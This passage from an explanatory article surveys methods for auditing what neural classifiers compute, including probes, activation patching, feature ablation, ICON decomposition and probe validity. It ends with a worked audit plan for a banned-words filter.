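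They then divided the replacement into two parts, its coordinate along the count direction and the rest. Copying the rest moved the answer as reliably as copying the whole activation, and copying the coordinate alone never moved it. However, the coordinate accounted for only 3–9% of the squared difference between two activations, so the rest was nearly the whole activation. The result shows that the output didn't depend on this linear coordinate, but not what it did depend on.

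A further test suggests that the whole-activation patch copied the answer rather than a count. In five of the six models, it was enough to copy the directions that the output stage uses to score answer tokens. The same directions carried the answer when the models copied a number from the prompt or looked one up in a list, tasks that involve no counting. By analogy, patching the last layer of a threshold classifier may copy a finished yes-or-no answer from one run to another.

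The researchers did find that some models responded to changes in the stored count. At every item position after a chosen point in the list, they shifted the part of the middle-layer activations that varied with the count. In three models, the reported number moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the stored count. Random shifts of the same size had a smaller effect or moved the answer the other way. The other three models hardly responded, possibly because they read the count at layers the researchers didn't test. If a threshold classifier responded as weakly as the first three models, getting it to treat a stored 6 as an 8 would take adding 4 to 10 items to the stored count. An auditor should therefore try several sizes of edit before concluding that the count has no effect.

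### Features that a probe reads

A probe's direction can affect the output even if most of the components the probe weights heavily do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly, answering True or False. This is also a threshold decision, because the answer depends on whether the score for True minus the score for False, called the margin, is above zero.

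The researchers divided the model's activations into 16,384 features, learned components of the kind that helped Gurnee and colleagues find the character count. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would move the margin. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

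| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 13–27%, depending on the number of features |
| As many features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| As many random features | 1% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |

The probe direction as a whole therefore affected the model's answers. But removing the features most closely aligned with it mainly changed the probe's output, and removing the features the model was most sensitive to, on their own, changed only 5.4% of the answers. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for those high only in the probe's ranking. All the main results come from one layer of one model.

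By measuring the margins, the researchers found effects that they could not see from the answers alone. As they removed more of the shared features, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The last 30 features still had an influence, because removing them raised the average margin from 0.10 to 1.87, after the earlier removals had lowered it from 2.28. For two kinds of statement, removing 16 shared features changed no answers, which the researchers think may be because the margins there were too large for the removal to reverse.

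### A drone benchmark

Sometimes an auditor can't intervene and has to rely on indirect evidence. Su and Zhang had to do this with AeroIntent, a benchmark of simulated drone videos in which a classifier must identify the drone's purpose, such as reconnaissance, strike or escape. The reported score on the benchmark is 71.56%, averaged over the five purposes. Su and Zhang wanted to know whether a classifier must work out the drone's motion to reach such a score, particularly its radial velocity, the speed at which it approaches or recedes. They trained their own classifiers on the benchmark's data and asked five questions in order, because a failure at one stage limits what the later ones can show.

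They first chose the simulator's value for radial velocity, because the value reconstructed from the images had a different sign for 7 of 20 flight programs. A description of the drone's path over a video's 16 frames had a correlation of 0.896 with this velocity, so the frames covered enough of the flight to determine it. But growth in the drone's apparent size, the most direct visual sign of approach, averaged only 0.26%.

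Next, they fitted linear probes for radial velocity to five kinds of image representation. The highest positive correlation on new flight programs was 0.080. Two single measurements of apparent motion had higher correlations, 0.257 and 0.203, but neither was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measurements tried.

The third question was whether the probes could have detected a signal if there had been one. Su and Zhang simulated their test and found that it would detect a correlation 80% of the time only if the correlation was at least 0.599. This limit is high because the 176 videos came from only 22 flight programs. A standard formula gives about the same limit for 29 independent videos, and 0.26 for 176. To check the limit, they added artificial signals that the probe could reach. They detected a correlation of 0.60 in 99% of trials and one of 0.45 in 58%, so the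 true limit was somewhat lower than the simulation suggested. As described earlier, they never detected signals that their procedure discarded before the probe. The audit therefore rules out a strong linear trace of radial velocity in the part of the representation that the probe examined, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed.

Su and Zhang addressed the fourth question, what the classifiers might be using instead, by looking for signs that they had memorised flight programs. The eight versions of each program differed in drone and payload. A classifier given only the drone's position and size in the frames identified the drone's purpose 94.3% of the time when its training data included other versions of the same program, but only 40.8% of the time on new programs. A classifier given the same measurements could also identify which of the 22 programs a video came from 93.7% of the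 time, compared with 4.5% by guessing. The accuracy of a classifier based on the drone's appearance and surroundings fell less on new programs, from 84.7% to 64.8%. It was still 63.8% accurate when the researchers blanked out the drone and 60.9% when they blanked out the background, so it probably relied on static details in both.

Su and Zhang could not test whether changing the radial velocity would change the answer, because no two videos differed in velocity alone and they could not render new ones from the released files. They also considered moving the activations along the direction fitted to radial velocity, but this direction largely overlapped with those that identified the flight program, so the edit would have changed both. An auditor who edits the count in a threshold classifier has the same problem, because the edit would also change the decision bit. However, the auditor can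 generate inputs in which the count varies and the answer stays the same.

The appearance classifier's design provided some of the strongest evidence. It averages its measurements over the 16 frames, so shuffling the frames left every prediction unchanged. Playing a video backwards turns an approaching drone into a receding one but gives the same average, so this classifier can't be using the direction of motion. It was still right about 65% of the time on new programs, which shows that a fairly high score doesn't require radial velocity. But the benchmark's own 71.56% came from a different classifier, and the audit doesn't establish what that classifier used.

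### Auditing several concepts together

Testing one quantity at a time can lead an auditor to blame the wrong one. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) make this case in *ICON decomposition* for audits of medical networks, which may rely on shortcuts such as scanner type or the patient's sex. If a disease network relies on sex, a probe for income will also succeed when sex and income are correlated in the test data. Separate probes also can't show whether the auditor has left out the concept that matters most, and their scores are hard to compare between layers.

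The ICON method divides the variation in a layer's activations among the listed concepts and the correct answer. It finds the weighted sum of concepts that varies most closely with some weighted sum of the activations, removes both, and repeats the search on what remains. Within each weighted sum of concepts, ICON assigns the concept with the largest weight all the variation it can explain, and assigns every other concept only the additional variation it explains. ICON reports the rest as unexplained.

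In one test, the researchers trained networks to recognise skin cancer and added an image of a microscope lens to some of the melanoma test pictures. One network was trained without the lens, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. As the researchers added the lens to more of the melanoma pictures, the share of importance that the linear probe assigned to it rose to as much as 12%, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers. Across ten networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma pictures, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. The lens was present in the early layers of both a clean network and one that had learned the shortcut, but only the second carried it through to the output.

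They also audited two networks that used brain scans, where nobody knew the correct audit result in advance. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate probes identified sex, body mass index and several other concepts, while ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. The researchers then retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, although the retrained network was also trained on fewer people.

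The other network estimated a person's age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the network's output to true age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. Probes ranked employment status and sex highly. A separate statistical test checked whether the estimate depended on each of eight concepts, after allowing for age and the other seven. It found a dependence on the three that ICON had ranked highest after age, and none on employment status or sex.

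For a layer that contains only the decision bit, ICON would correctly attribute all the variation to the decision and none to the count, while a separate count probe would score 0.75. ICON can't separate the count from the decision bit when a layer holds both with equal variance. They tie for the largest weight, and ICON attributes nearly nine tenths of the variation to whichever comes first. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the data determines how to divide shared variation, and that ICON follows a convention chosen to reduce false alarms. They recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests, because ICON doesn't change anything in the network.

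### Probes that respond to something else

An auditor who edits a count along a probe's direction needs to know that the probe responds to the count and not also to something correlated with it. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example with a target T and an irrelevant attribute N, both 0 or 1. The scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1,

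both rank every input with T = 1 above every input with T = 0, so both are perfectly accurate. But only the second changes when N changes and T does not.

Klein measured this effect in two language models. One task was to recognise whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the irrelevant attribute was the review's opinion of the food. In the probes' training data, the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. On one model, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, though all these probes were about as accurate as the best one. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in biographies, changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap.

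When Klein trained the probes on data in which the target and the irrelevant attribute were uncorrelated, most of the systematic effect disappeared, although individual restaurant reviews still shifted. Choosing the probe that did best on examples where the two did not match also helped in most cases, with little loss of accuracy. Klein does not claim that probes are invalid in general. Klein edited the text, not the activations, so these experiments show what a probe responds to rather than what the model uses.

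An auditor probing for the count can remove its correlation with length by using the same lengths for every count, as Garcia did. The auditor can't remove the count's correlation with the decision this way, because the count determines the decision, and has to hold the decision fixed with same-label probes instead.

### Auditing the banned-words filter

Suppose a company trained a neural network to flag messages with at least three banned words, and an auditor wants to know whether it does so by counting them. The auditor starts by writing messages with 0 to 8 banned words, using the same range of lengths for each count and varying which banned words appear and where. Messages with two or three banned words need the most attention. If the network makes no mistakes on 1,000 independent messages with two and 1,000 with three, its error rate for each is probably below 0.3% on messages like these.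 If the company only wants to know whether the network flags the right messages, the auditor should spend the remaining time testing more varied messages, because the network can be right without counting.

Otherwise, the auditor next runs probes at every layer and position. If counts from 0 to 8 are equally common, a count probe would reach an R² of 0.675 from the classifier's answer alone, so the auditor fits probes on messages that share a label and compares them with the baselines described earlier. Before interpreting a failure to find the count, the auditor plants an artificial count signal in the activations and checks that the whole procedure detects it. With 2,000 independent messages of one label, a simple test should detect a correlation of about 0.06 four times out of five.

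Even if only interventions can show that the classifier uses a count, probes are worth running first because they need far fewer runs of the network. In a network with 24 layers and 100 positions, a single run on each of 1,000 messages supplies the activations for every probe. Patching each position at each layer separately, for 1,000 pairs of messages, would take 2.4 million runs. Huang and Chang's results show that the best places to probe and to patch can differ, so the auditor should also patch some places where the probes did badly, perhaps a whole layer at a time. Probes also help to interpret a patch because, as Huang and Chang point out, patching can show that a position affects the answer without showing what information it carries.

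At the places that matter, the auditor patches whole activations between messages with two banned words and messages with four. As a control, the auditor also patches between different messages with the same count. The first kind of patch should change the answer if the place carries whatever decides it, and the control should not. The auditor then edits only the count, along a direction fitted on messages that all get the same answer, and records both the answer and the score. These edits should include changes that cross the limit, subtractions applied to every message, and random changes of the same size.

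| Result | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| The filter is right on all the test messages, and the auditor has done no internal tests | "On messages like these, the filter flags those with three or more banned words." |
| Same-label probes find nothing but detect a planted signal with a correlation of 0.1 | "In the places tested, linear probes found no trace of the count beyond the answer, and would have detected a similar signal with a correlation of 0.1." |
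| A same-label probe recovers the exact count, but editing it changes neither the answer nor the score | "The count can be read here, but our edits to it did not affect the output." |
| Edits from four to two change the answer, and random edits don't | "The filter's answer depends on a part of this activation that carries information about the count." |
| Subtracting 1 reverses the answer for every flagged message | "The filter behaves as if it uses a count capped at three." |
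| Subtracting 1 reverses the answer only for messages with three banned words, subtracting 2 only for those with three or four, and so on up to seven | "For up to eight banned words, the filter compares an exact count at this layer with its limit." |

The auditor can't conclude from the third result that the filter doesn't use the count. The filter may read a second copy of the count at another position, or a non-linear version that the edit left unchanged. To support that conclusion, the auditor would have to edit all the copies at once, and could still miss one.

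Once the auditor knows which count the filter uses and where, the probes become useful again for monitoring. Each time the company retrains the filter, someone can rerun the same-label probe in a few minutes. If the probe's R² has fallen from 0.99 to 0.30, the new filter may store the count differently or not at all, and the auditor needs to repeat the interventions before relying on the old findings.
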